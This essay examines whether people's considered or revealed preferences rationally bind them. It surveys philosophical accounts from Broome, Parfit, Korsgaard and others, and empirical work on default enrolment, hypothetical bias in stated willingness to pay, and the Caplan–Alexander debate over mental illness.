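Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no such standard. They criticise measuring welfare by "preference purification", the attempt to work out what someone would have preferred without errors of reasoning. Their objection also applies to the claim that people are rationally bound to act on their purified preferences.

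The argument begins with choices that depend on apparently irrelevant circumstances. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for those who already had the mug and $3.12 for those choosing. In another experiment, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon than if they chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time.

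Psychologists can explain both results. People focus more on losing a mug than on gaining one, and hungry people find it easier to imagine being hungry. But these explanations do not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high, or whether an apple is the right snack.

According to Infante and colleagues, anyone who thinks there must be a correct answer treats people as if each had an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell. This agent reasons without error and has a single consistent ranking, which the shell distorts. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to Hausman, they explain that the agent is a metaphor for an assumed capacity to form consistent preferences whatever the circumstances. They see no general reason to think that people have this capacity.

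Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, and one might identify the rational agent with the slow kind. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to support automatic thinking when that runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

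They also argue that perfect reasoning might not be enough to settle what a person prefers. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all available information, including how healthy the fruit is for him and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts do not settle which is better overall. SuperReasoner feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent item, and following it violates no principle of reasoning, so his choices may also depend on the display. If we insisted that he rank cake and fruit regardless of the display, he might have to do so arbitrarily, and an arbitrary ranking would not show what Joe really prefers.

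SuperReasoner is a serious problem for Harsanyi's definition because he has the information and state of mind it requires. Someone in his position may have no true preference to discover.

### Replies to the objection

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) retells Hausman's example of someone who generally cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge. Hausman thinks it is uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

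Infante and colleagues answer by describing such a person more fully, as a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance but also about small pleasures. He values sticking to resolutions but thinks spontaneity has a place. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. We might ask Joe which of these moments best represents his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

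Beck instead suggests that purified preferences are those a person would have if her attitudes met the requirements of "structural rationality", such as consistency, which he assumes she accepts. No process inside her needs to produce them. This avoids the inner agent, but a person can often become consistent in more than one way. If a student values the same mug at $3 when choosing and $7 when selling, she could settle on either figure or on one in between, and the requirement that her valuations match does not favour any of these.

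Fumagalli also argues that the conditions for an informed preference concern the preference itself, not how the person formed it. To show that economists can apply such conditions without assuming a hidden ranking, he describes Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's approach. They count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices between the two vary with irrelevant circumstances, they treat it as undetermined which is better, unless some of her choices rest on a demonstrable mistake. She makes such a mistake if she misunderstands her options, despite having information that should have corrected her, and would have chosen differently had she understood them.

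On this approach, economists can judge some purchases of the mug without finding its true value. If the student's valuations always fall between $3 and $7, buying it for $2 is good for her and buying it for $8 is not. At prices between $3 and $7, there may be no answer. Fumagalli adds that inconsistencies are rarely so widespread that economists can draw no conclusions. In experiments, people have also been willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the problem.

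Critics can object that an informed preference is either one the person already has, which brings back the need for psychological evidence, or one she would have in other circumstances, which may have little to do with her. Fumagalli responds that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off. He also claims that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Hausman rejects that claim and treats preferences only as evidence of welfare. The view that considered preferences bind does not depend on who is right, because people can have reason to act on preferences that have little to do with their own welfare.

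Fumagalli's defence seems to succeed against the charge that informed preferences require an inner agent, but it relies on accepting that people sometimes have no informed preference between two options. That is less of a problem for a theory of what individuals may rationally do than for a planner who has to decide where to put the cake. Suppose the woman favours the novel when she thinks calmly at her desk and rest when she thinks calmly on the sofa, and makes no mistake in either place. She may then have no considered preference between them, and if so, this view allows her to do either.

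An akratic evening is different because the woman watches television while judging that writing would be better. Her judgement and her choice conflict, and we can see this without imagining a perfect reasoner or choosing between her moods. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that it may be reasonable to describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two systems in conflict. Even so, the woman should not assume that her judgement is right and her choice is wrong, because she may be avoiding her desk for reasons as good as Emily's.

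## The view that no preference binds by itself

Suppose the woman has the facts, has reflected carefully, and prefers to write. Many philosophers deny that this preference gives her any reason to write beyond whatever makes the novel worth writing. They would say the same about the preference for television that her past choices reveal, so on their view neither preference binds her just because it is hers.

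### The bootstrapping objection

The main argument for this view began as an argument about intentions. As Piller recounts in *The Bootstrapping Objection* (2013), Michael Bratman raised it in 1981 as a problem for the idea that intentions are reasons. John Broome later used it to reject that idea, notably in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2010), which first appeared in 2001.

Suppose a woman has equally strong reasons to write tonight and to watch television, and she decides to watch. If an intention is a reason, she now has more reason to watch and therefore ought to, although a minute earlier she could reasonably have done either. Broome finds it implausible that people can make it the case that they ought to do something just by deciding to do it.

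The view that preferring something gives a person a reason to do it has a problem. Someone who came to prefer throwing her laptop into the river would have a reason to throw it, and if the preference were strong enough, that reason might outweigh the loss of the laptop. Such reasons would be especially easy to acquire if revealed preferences provided them, because a person can form a revealed preference by habit. Someone who watched television for nine evenings, for no good reason, would then have a reason to watch on the tenth.

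According to Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang accept a limited version of the idea, in which intentions make this kind of difference only when someone has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. This avoids the result about the laptop, since nobody has sufficient reason to throw one into a river. But it still allows a decision to turn a permissible evening of television into a required one, and Brunero argues that a version of the objection defeats this view too.

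Piller thinks the objection fails in every version, including those about belief. Broome argues that if beliefs were reasons, every belief would be a reason for itself, because everyone accepts that if p is true, then p is true. Piller replies with a probabilistic account of reasons, on which A is a reason to believe B if A makes B more probable. When someone's confidence in p changes, a standard rule for updating gives

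new P(p) = P(p given p) × new P(p) + P(p given not-p) × new P(not-p).

The first conditional probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the rule just sets her new confidence in p equal to itself, and believing p adds no support for p.

This reply does not help much with preferences, where the worry is that a preference would support an act. Another of Piller's points applies better. He imagines a philosopher who has had many papers rejected but still believes he is better than average, and who infers that his luck will change. Even if the inference is good, his conclusion is no more reasonable than that belief. Similarly, someone who thinks preferences are reasons could say that only reasonable preferences are reasons. But then she has to explain what makes a preference reasonable. If it is the value of the thing preferred, that value could be the reason without the preference.

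### Narrow and wide scope

Even if preferences give no reasons, something seems wrong with a person who prefers watching television to writing and, without changing her mind, writes. (This assumes that a preference is a state of mind that she can act against.) Broome has a way to explain what is wrong without bootstrapping. He applies it to beliefs and intentions, but we can apply it to preferences too, by distinguishing two requirements that sound alike:

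- **Narrow scope:** if she prefers to watch television, then rationality requires her to watch it.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if she prefers to watch television, she watches it.

If the narrow requirement holds and she prefers to watch television, she is required to watch it. The wide requirement only rules out preferring to watch while not watching, so she can satisfy it either by watching or by no longer preferring to. Similarly, someone who prefers to throw her laptop into the river can satisfy the wide requirement by losing the preference and keeping the laptop.

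| The woman | Narrow requirement | Wide requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers television and watches it | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Prefers television and writes | Violated | Violated |
| Stops preferring television and writes | Does not apply | Satisfied |

The two requirements count the same evenings as violations. Kolodny (2007) argues that if they apply to the state a person is in, the choice between them matters only as much as the difference between not violating a requirement and satisfying one. The choice matters more if they apply to how she should get out of a conflict. A narrow requirement of this kind would require her to move from the preference to watching, while a wide one would also let her move from not watching to dropping the preference.

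Kolodny thinks that some requirements of the second kind are narrow. For example, if the woman concludes that she ought to write, she can sensibly form the intention to write because of that conclusion, but it would be strange for her to drop the conclusion because she lacks the intention. Preferences seem more flexible than judgements. If she starts writing, finds that she enjoys it and stops preferring television, she has made no obvious mistake, though the change is sensible because she enjoys writing, not merely because she is doing it.

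### Kolodny's challenge

Under the wide requirement, the woman may drop her preference for television, but she may not write while keeping it. Kolodny asks what reason she has to obey this requirement. If writing is the better use of her evening, she has most reason to write, even while she prefers television. If watching television is better, she already has a reason to watch it, and matching her preference gives her no further reason.

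As Piller describes Kolodny's position, principles of consistency and means-end reasoning only appear to determine what people ought to do. When people ought to do what these principles require, it is entirely because of facts about the world. Broome is agnostic about whether people have reason to comply with wide requirements.

Kolodny still has to explain why irrationality seems like a fault. Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, asks whether rationality has the kind of authority that morality and prudence have and etiquette and freemasonry lack. Kolodny's answer, the Transparency Account, is that rationality only seems to have this authority. Rational requirements govern how people respond to their own beliefs about reasons. If the woman believes she has conclusive reason to write, she will feel that she must write, but she feels this because she thinks she has that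 reason, not because rationality has authority of its own.

Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails, and Kolodny published a reply in 2009. If the explanation does work, it gives the woman no cause to worry about departing from her revealed preference. She may have watched television on nine evenings without ever believing that she had good reason to, in which case the pressure would have no source.

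### Parfit on what is worth wanting

Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving, rather than from preferences. He separates what people have reason to do from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. It may be rational for someone who falsely believes that their hotel is on fire to jump into the canal, but they have no reason to jump. And a patient who doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save their life has most reason to take it, although taking it would be irrational.

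Parfit rejects two theories that base reasons on desires. On the first, we have a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfil one of our present desires. On the second, we have a reason to do something if and only if we would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. The second theory is close to the view that considered preferences bind, so on Parfit's account the woman's reflective preference for writing does not give her a reason to write either.

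He has to explain why so many people believe that desires give reasons, and his answer is that people mostly want things worth having. If the novel is worth writing, the woman has a reason to want to write it and a reason to write it. She would have a reason to write it even if she didn't want to.

Desires can still matter indirectly. If she longs for television so much that she would be distracted and unhappy spending the evening at her desk, she has some reason to watch. Parfit would say that the distraction and unhappiness give her this reason, even though her desire causes them. The strength of the reason depends on how bad the evening would be, not on how strongly she wants to watch.

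So the woman may ignore her revealed preference without fault, provided that she does not ignore facts that matter, such as how much she needs rest. But Parfit's account assumes that we can have reasons to have one aim rather than another, even when neither is a means to anything else. He thinks these are among the most important practical reasons and that desire-based theories cannot explain them. A Humean would reply that there are no such reasons to explain.

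*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) also bases reasons for taking means on the independent reasons for the end. If the novel is worth writing, this view seems to give the woman a reason to buy a book about finding a publisher, even if she will never write a page. The paper tries to avoid this consequence by arguing that the instrumental principle requires people to take the means for the sake of the end. Buying the book as part of publishing a novel is then a different option from just buying it, and she has no instrumental reason to just buy it.

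### Korsgaard on required ends

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) also doubts that a preference binds by itself. She argues that the word "preference" is misleading because it can refer to two different rankings. One is natural, perhaps based on how strongly a person desires each thing. The other is a normative ranking of which things she ought to pursue over others. If the woman's preference for television is natural, we still need to know why she should follow it. If it is normative, telling her to do what she prefers only tells her to do what she ought to do.

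Saying that people should do what they "really want" does not help either. An addict does want heroin, in one familiar sense. Korsgaard thinks that people who deny this are relying on an unstated view about what it is rational to want. The instrumental principle cannot provide that view, because it does not specify what our ends should be.

Korsgaard concludes in her earlier essay that nobody could be required to take the means to their ends unless reason also required some ends. She bases both requirements on agents' autonomy, or power to determine what they do. On this account, someone who wills an end does more than wish for it. She sets herself to bring it about, which involves using the means. If a woman who usually spends her evenings watching television has willed to finish a novel, she must write or give up that end. Her past evenings do not bind her in the same way, because a pattern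 that an observer finds in her behaviour is not an end she has set herself.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that people need not take the means to things they merely happen to desire. But he denies that they must endorse an end before the instrumental principle applies to it. For example, the woman might reorganise her whole week to free an evening for television while thinking she ought to be writing. Her planning would show a kind of instrumental rationality, although she does not approve of its aim.

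Wallace explains this by separating choosing from judging. Choosing an end means committing to a plan, which takes more than a desire but does not require thinking the plan is good. His example is a teacher who goes to the beach without really accepting that its pleasures are a reason to skip class. If Wallace is right, the instrumental principle can apply to an end that nothing requires and that the agent herself thinks is bad. But it applies to the woman only if she is committed to the end now, and having chosen television on other nights does not commit her tonight.

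### Hubin's defence of groundless rationality

Hubin thinks that instrumental rationality does not depend on any ends being rationally required. He distinguishes two claims that his critics tend to treat as one. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that a reason to pursue an end gives an agent a reason to take the means to it. The second is that reasons ultimately depend on the agent's own contingent attitudes, such as what she values for its own sake. Hubin concedes that the second claim goes beyond a principle about means, but he replies that it was always part of the Humean theory, so Korsgaard has not forced Humeans to add anything to their view.

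The philosopher Warren Quinn questioned whether attitudes could give someone a reason to act. He imagined being in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, and he could not see how this state gave him any reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees that it gives no reason, but denies that being disposed to do something amounts to being in favour of it. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, and this does not show that they value doing so.

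This reply counts against giving revealed preferences any authority. If the woman's preference for television is only a disposition to choose it, she is in the same position as Quinn's radio man.

Hubin suspects that Quinn would not be satisfied even if we added feelings to the disposition, such as pleasure in the radio and regret at missing a chance to turn it on. Behind this lies a puzzle about three claims:

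1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. Ends cannot convey reasons unless there are reasons for those ends.
3. Reason cannot assess ultimate ends in themselves.

Together these claims imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Korsgaard responds that reason requires some ends. Hubin rejects the second claim, using a comparison with law.

Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product. A statute is valid if a more basic valid law authorises it, but this chain must end. Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic law must also be valid, and could say only that its validity is "presupposed". H. L. A. Hart replied that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. It provides the test of validity within a legal system because people accept it. Hart compared Kelsen's position to saying that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre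 bar in Paris is correct.

For Hubin, a person's ultimate ends play the role of Hart's basic rule. They are brute facts about her psychology, neither rational nor irrational in themselves. For an action to be rationally advisable is simply for it to be suitably related to those facts. So if writing tonight would best serve what the woman values, she does not also need a reason to value the novel. Hubin argues that anyone who insists she does is assuming that the Humean theory is false, since the theory says that ultimate ends need no such support.

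Hubin accepts that "rationally advisable" on this view means less than many philosophers want it to mean. The term describes what is advisable from the agent's own point of view and does not settle what she should do from every point of view. For example, he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

Hubin's defence shows that the Humean position is coherent, and that Korsgaard cannot refute it just by asking for a further ground. It is less successful against someone who says a "reason" must be more than the Humean position says it is. Hart could claim that people normally use the word "valid" only within a system of rules, and Hubin admits that nothing similar is true of "reason". So the woman could agree that writing best serves what she values and still ask whether she ought to write. Hubin can reply that if she means "ought" in his sense, she has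 already answered her question.

### Finlay's doubt about the instrumental norm

Finlay shares Hubin's view that normativity depends on desire, but denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. He revises the requirement step by step to show that no version is both reasonable and possible to violate.

Suppose a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and he can get one only by stealing it. If he had to take the means to his end, he would have to steal, which is unreasonable. He should be allowed to give up the end instead, so the requirement needs wide scope. But people cannot drop desires at will, and it may be unreasonable to ask them to, as Finlay's example about world peace shows. Finlay therefore replaces desire with intention. If someone intends an end and believes that some act is necessary for it, she must intend the act or stop intending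 the end.

Finlay thinks this version is reasonable but impossible to violate. To intend an end is to intend to do what will bring it about. Suppose someone wants to avoid stepping on a kitten in the dark and believes she must turn on the light to see it. As long as she intends to spot the kitten, she will direct her efforts at turning on the light. She may also know that the light will startle the fish, but she does not intend to startle them, because startling them plays no part in spotting the kitten.

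Weak-willed people seem to be counterexamples. Finlay considers a smoker who has resolved to quit but lights another cigarette. He can smoke this one and still quit tomorrow, so he has not yet failed to do anything that quitting requires. If he had resolved never to smoke again from that moment, Finlay cannot imagine him lighting up while still intending to keep the resolution. He must have abandoned it, perhaps telling himself that this one will be the last.

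This describes many of the woman's evenings well. She can intend to finish her novel and still watch television tonight, because she can always write tomorrow. The last possible evening is harder to explain. Suppose she knows she must finish a chapter by morning but sits miserably in front of the television, insisting that she still intends to finish. Finlay has to say that she has given up the intention. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that someone who feels conflict and guilt may still have the end, but Finlay replies that people can feel guilty about ends they only desire. Neither her guilt nor her failure to write seems to settle whether she still has the intention.

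Finlay can still explain why we tell people what they ought to do, because he thinks every "ought" is relative to some end. A viewer of a crime documentary may say the murderer should have used a gun, without sharing the murderer's aims or thinking that reason commanded him to use one. Similarly, the woman ought to write relative to the end of finishing the novel, and she ought to watch television relative to the end of resting. Each "ought" has authority for her only to the extent that she cares about its end. If she writes tonight because she cares more about the novel, she breaks no rule of reason by ignoring what her earlier choices revealed.

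## What a gap between words and deeds shows

Suppose that what the woman ought to do depends on what she cares about. A sceptical friend may think the way she spends her evenings is enough to show what that is. If she wrote for half an hour each evening before turning on the television, she would have a draft in a year or two. She would have to give up very little to do this and she doesn't do it, so the friend concludes that she doesn't really want to write a novel.

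### The inference from cheap means

The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan often argue in this way:

1. People say that they want X, and they do Y to get it.
2. They could get X by doing C, which is cheap.
3. They do not do C.
4. So X is worth less to them than the price of C, and they don't care much about it.

Caplan gives the example of employers, who say they want intelligent staff and check applicants' school records to find them. An IQ test would be a cheap way to do this, but employers seldom give one, which suggests that they aren't mainly looking for intelligence. Hanson's example is people who say they want to help the distant future. They lobby for policies they think will help, but almost nobody invests money and lets it grow for later generations. Hanson infers that people care little about the distant future.

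Arguments like these can uncover motives that people don't mention. An employer who insists on a degree may want evidence that applicants will conform to others' expectations, which an IQ test would not provide.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Caplan's conclusion about most employers but thinks the argument for it is invalid. The argument uses people's inefficiency in pursuing X as evidence that they don't want X, but they may want X and simply be inefficient. Step 4 follows only if people generally find and take the most efficient way to get what they want, and Mowshowitz denies that they do. Someone who discovers that she cares about the distant future, for example, is more likely to do something that people around her already do than to work out the most effective way to help it.

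The argument assumes that people know C is an option. Hanson has also suggested that if universities really wanted the best students, they would use prediction markets, in which people would bet on applicants' prospects. But many universities may never have heard of the idea.

It also assumes that people believe C works. Someone who would gladly help later generations may doubt that her investment will earn what Hanson expects, escape confiscation and eventually be spent on something useful.

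People must also be able to do C, and it is doubtful that the woman who resolves every Sunday to write, and then does not, is able to. C must have no hidden drawbacks either. Giving applicants an IQ test, for example, is socially awkward and, in the United States, may expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit, although Caplan denies that the legal risk explains much.

Hanson and Caplan could count ignorance, doubt and awkwardness among the drawbacks of C. Employers would then still be judging that the drawbacks of tests outweigh the benefits. But this saves the argument only by weakening its conclusion. Most employers could readily admit that they care less about intelligence than about avoiding awkwardness, risk and the trouble of finding out, and the argument would now show no more than that.

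Failing to do C is evidence of indifference only to the extent that people who want X are more likely to do C than people who don't. Suppose the friend initially thinks the woman is as likely to want to write a novel as not. If 99 per cent of indifferent people and 90 per cent of people who care fail to do C, her failure raises the probability that she is indifferent from 50 to 52 per cent. If only 20 per cent of people who care fail to do C, the probability rises to 83 per cent.

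We cannot easily tell which case Hanson's example resembles. Almost nobody invests for the distant future, but he can explain this by saying that almost nobody cares about it. To find out, we would have to look at people who have shown in some other way that they care, perhaps by giving up a career, and see whether they invest.

The inference can get stronger with time. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that IQ tests have existed for about a century, so employers who wanted to use them have had time to start. Mowshowitz agreed that neglect is much better evidence of indifference when a method is well known, easy to copy and reasonably priced. So the friend has a stronger case if the woman has known for ten years that half an hour a night would be enough than if she worked it out last month.

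### When people lack the option they want

People sometimes fail to choose what they want because nobody offers it to them. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Stafford uses the writer Tom Slee's example of a man who falls down a well and whose friend offers to throw him a rope for $1,000,000. If the man pays, he shows that he would rather lose the money than die, but not that he wanted to buy a rope at that price.

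Stafford also retells the economist George Akerlof's story about used cars. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a reliable car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, but she can't tell them apart. If she thinks the chances are even, she might offer $12,000. Owners of reliable cars want at least $14,000, so they refuse. She realises that anyone who accepts must be selling a defective car, so she lowers her offer to $10,000 and buys a defective car. An observer who knew only that both kinds were on the market might conclude that she didn't care about reliability, although she would have paid $4,000 more for a reliable car.

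The economist Timur Kuran gives a political example in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990). A man who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not, which Kuran calls a truism. This doesn't show that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out. He was choosing whether to riot, not who should govern. If he privately supports the government but it is also dangerous to say so, his words will match his deeds, and both will give a false impression of what he wants.

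The woman's evenings raise a similar problem. Each night she chooses between an hour of television and an hour at her desk, usually when she is tired. She never gets to choose directly between a life in which she has written a novel and one in which she has not.

### Mental illness as unusual preference

In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) applies the idea that people's actions reveal what they want to people whom psychiatrists consider ill. He builds on the views of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain what people consume by their preferences and by constraints on what they can have or do. Caplan treats influenza and paralysis as constraints because they reduce what a person can do, but he argues that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences. On this account, an alcoholic has an exceptionally strong taste for alcohol compared with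 work or family, and someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes work and likes variety.

Many alcoholics say they want to stop. Caplan thinks this is easy to explain, because expressing regret is a good way to escape blame and punishment. He takes a similar view of everyday excuses, writing on Econlib (2018) that "I can't come to your party" usually means the speaker would rather do something else.

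Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to separate preferences from constraints. It asks whether incentives alone could change what someone does. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man will not make him walk. If pointing one at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along. Caplan also cites evidence from milder incentives. Studies usually find that people consume noticeably less of a hard drug when its price rises. He also reports that a high percentage of heavy users quit for a moderate payment under "contingency management", which rewards drug users for abstaining.

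This is good evidence against the claim that addicts cannot do otherwise. It is weaker evidence about what they want, because an incentive large enough to change someone's behaviour may outweigh a serious difficulty. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist Alexander (2015) compares Alice, who has depression and ADHD, with Bob, an ambitious executive who has the flu. This week both go home early, fail to concentrate and lie in bed, though both would like to be working. Caplan attributes Alice's behaviour to her preferences and Bob's to a constraint.

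Caplan's own test seems to treat Bob and Alice alike, since a gun would probably get Bob to the office too. Caplan can reply that the flu reduces what Bob is able to do, so even a gun could not make him finish a marathon. But that isn't why Bob stayed at home. He could have reached his desk, but he felt too exhausted to try. If Bob can choose to stay in bed without being content there, so can Alice.

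Alexander thinks the distinction between preferences and constraints breaks down in cases like these. He imagines that someone secretly implants a device in you that releases interferon, a drug that can cause severe depression. An antidote keeps you as active as ever, but when it runs out, you lie in bed all day. We could say that your preferences have changed or that you are short of antidote, but neither description would show that you have the life you want.

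His best case against dismissing what alcoholics say is that of a man who stops drinking and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a terrible day he gets drunk, is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and returns to his meetings after he recovers. If he is only pretending to want to stay sober, he has kept up the pretence through more than 450 meetings. Szasz's principle that actions speak louder than words applies to the meetings as well as to the drinking, so the man's actions do not all support the same conclusion.

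Caplan accepts that models of a divided self might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but denies that they fit a heavy user who only wants to be left alone. Alexander replies that most patients want to be rid of their disorder, or at least of its worst parts. He estimates that about 95 per cent of psychiatric outpatients and about half of psychiatric inpatients came by choice. Those figures leave out people who never seek treatment, who are the most likely to fit Caplan's description. Even someone who insists on drinking himself to death may, like the man in the well, be taking the best option he has. Alexander suggests that he may be using alcohol to forget traumatic memories, and might gladly accept something healthier that worked as well.

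The two have continued to disagree. In a later reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan stressed that he had described only "a large fraction" of mental illness as unusual preference and was not convinced that all of it was. Alexander (2020) reports in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* that Caplan also said he had already acknowledged the grey areas and that they were small.

Caplan rejects the charge of behaviourism too. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, he says that strange behaviour usually stems from strange preferences, and that people act strangely because they genuinely want to. This makes his position harder to defend with the gun test. If preferences are wants that cause behaviour, he needs evidence of what patients want, and the test shows only what they could do.

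### What automatic enrolment shows about choices

Choices can be poor evidence of wants even when nobody is ill and the options are simple. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new staff, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), the vast majority of participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and investments, a combination that hardly any of those who had enrolled themselves chose.

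Like the enrolment rates Laibson compared, the difference is little evidence that people hired under the new rules cared more about saving. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

Later research suggests the effect on saving is smaller than it first appeared. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (*Smaller than We Thought?*, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies did, suggests the policies raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income. Their fullest estimate is 0.6 per cent.

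Much of the difference arises because other workers catch up. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among people hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25 per cent in their first month to about 80 per cent by their twentieth. Many of the people whom a firm enrolled automatically later made other choices. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of workers accepted the first automatic increase. Workers who changed jobs often lost employer contributions, and people leaving a firm took 42 per cent of their account balances as cash.

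The fullest estimate assumes that people who leave a firm will behave the same way in later jobs with similar plans, and Choi and colleagues caution that nine firms is a small sample. Some of the rise in participation may also come from non-savers leaving the firm. Even so, many workers who looked indifferent to retirement seem only to have been slow to join, which counts against judging workers by their first month.

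They may also have had good reason to wait. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which joining, leaving or changing one's contributions costs a worker the equivalent of $250, and workers don't fully own the employer's contributions until after two years. New workers then gain little by joining at once, and workers whom the firm has enrolled gain little by leaving, so it is sensible for both groups to do nothing. A critic might suspect that $250 is too much for filling in a form and partly reflects procrastination. On either explanation, a small obstacle determined people's first choices, so those choices show little about how much they value saving.

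The withdrawals also do not prove that people enrolled by their employer never wanted to save, because some people received the cash without choosing to. American employers may close a departing worker's account and pay out the money if it holds less than $1,000 and the worker gives no other instructions.

### What people say they would pay

Stated preferences have their own bias, which researchers can measure by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. In one method, a participant names the most she would pay for a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the mug at that price; otherwise she cannot have it. If the mug is worth $5 to her, she does best to name $5, because naming $8 could force her to pay $7, and naming $3 could make her miss the chance to buy it for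 $4.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay for a product and what they really would pay. The stated amount was 21 per cent higher on average. The gap was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. It was also about 10 percentage points larger when researchers inferred the stated amount from hypothetical choices between products than when they asked for it directly. Many people in marketing had expected the opposite, because choosing between products is more like shopping than naming a price is.

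Other reviews find larger gaps. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites an analysis by Foster and Burrows in which the median overstatement was 39 per cent. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, based on 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that people overstate by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 159 comparisons from 50 papers and finds that the average hypothetical amount was about 3.2 times the real one. The reviews cover different kinds of goods and do not all average the same way. A few studies with very large overstatements can raise a mean substantially while hardly changing a median.

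Even the larger figures do not make people's answers worthless. Suppose someone would pay up to $100 for a coat but says she would pay up to $121. She correctly says that she would buy it at $80 and would not at $150. Her words and deeds conflict only at prices between $100 and $121. If she overstated by a factor of 3.2, they would conflict at any price between $100 and $320, and a seller would be foolish to rely on her answer.

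Some of the gap may come from people answering a slightly different question. In an anecdote that Stafford retells, a man passing a sports-car showroom says he would really like one of the cars, and his friend, an economist, says he wouldn't, since he hasn't bought one. The man means he would like one if he had the money to spare. Schmidt and Bijmolt likewise note that people's budgets don't limit their answers when they don't have to pay.

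The gap can also be very small. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, Aoki and Akai (2022) asked people in Japan to choose between oranges with different prices and carbon emissions. Participants making real purchases were willing to pay 0.53 yen for each gram of carbon saved, compared with 0.52 yen for those making hypothetical choices in the laboratory.

Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answer. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examines twelve studies of such warnings. Three found that the warnings worked, and four had mixed results. Convincing people that their answers matter may help more. According to Quality Assurance Magazine, a meta-analysis by Penn and Hu found that this reduced the gap by 95 per cent. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) notes that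 careful questions about hypothetical choices help predict real ones, although worries about systematic bias remain.

The friend therefore has reason to discount what the woman says at parties, where nothing is at stake for her. He has less reason to ignore her careful answer to a more specific question, such as whether she would give up two evenings a week until spring.

### What someone would do in other circumstances

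Jessica Taylor proposes that a claim about someone's values should predict not only what that person does now, but also what they would do in substantially different circumstances. They might, for example, have different information or different expectations about how others will behave. Kuran's rioter may want a new government, or he may riot only because he is afraid to stay on the sidelines. Both explanations fit what he does now, but they predict different behavior when it is safe to stay at home. He should still riot if he wants a new government, and stay at home if he was only afraid.

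Automatic enrolment comes close to an experiment of this kind. Employers changed what happened to workers who did nothing, but workers could still choose whether to save. Participation changed so much that a simple preference for or against saving could not fully explain it.

Taylor's proposal needs a limit on which changes count. The woman would write tonight if someone paid her $10,000, but this would not show that she wants to write a novel. The payment gives her a new reason to write, just as a gun gives an alcoholic a new reason to stay sober. A better test removes a possible obstacle. We could offer the alcoholic another way to cope with his memories, or see what the woman does on an evening when she isn't tired.

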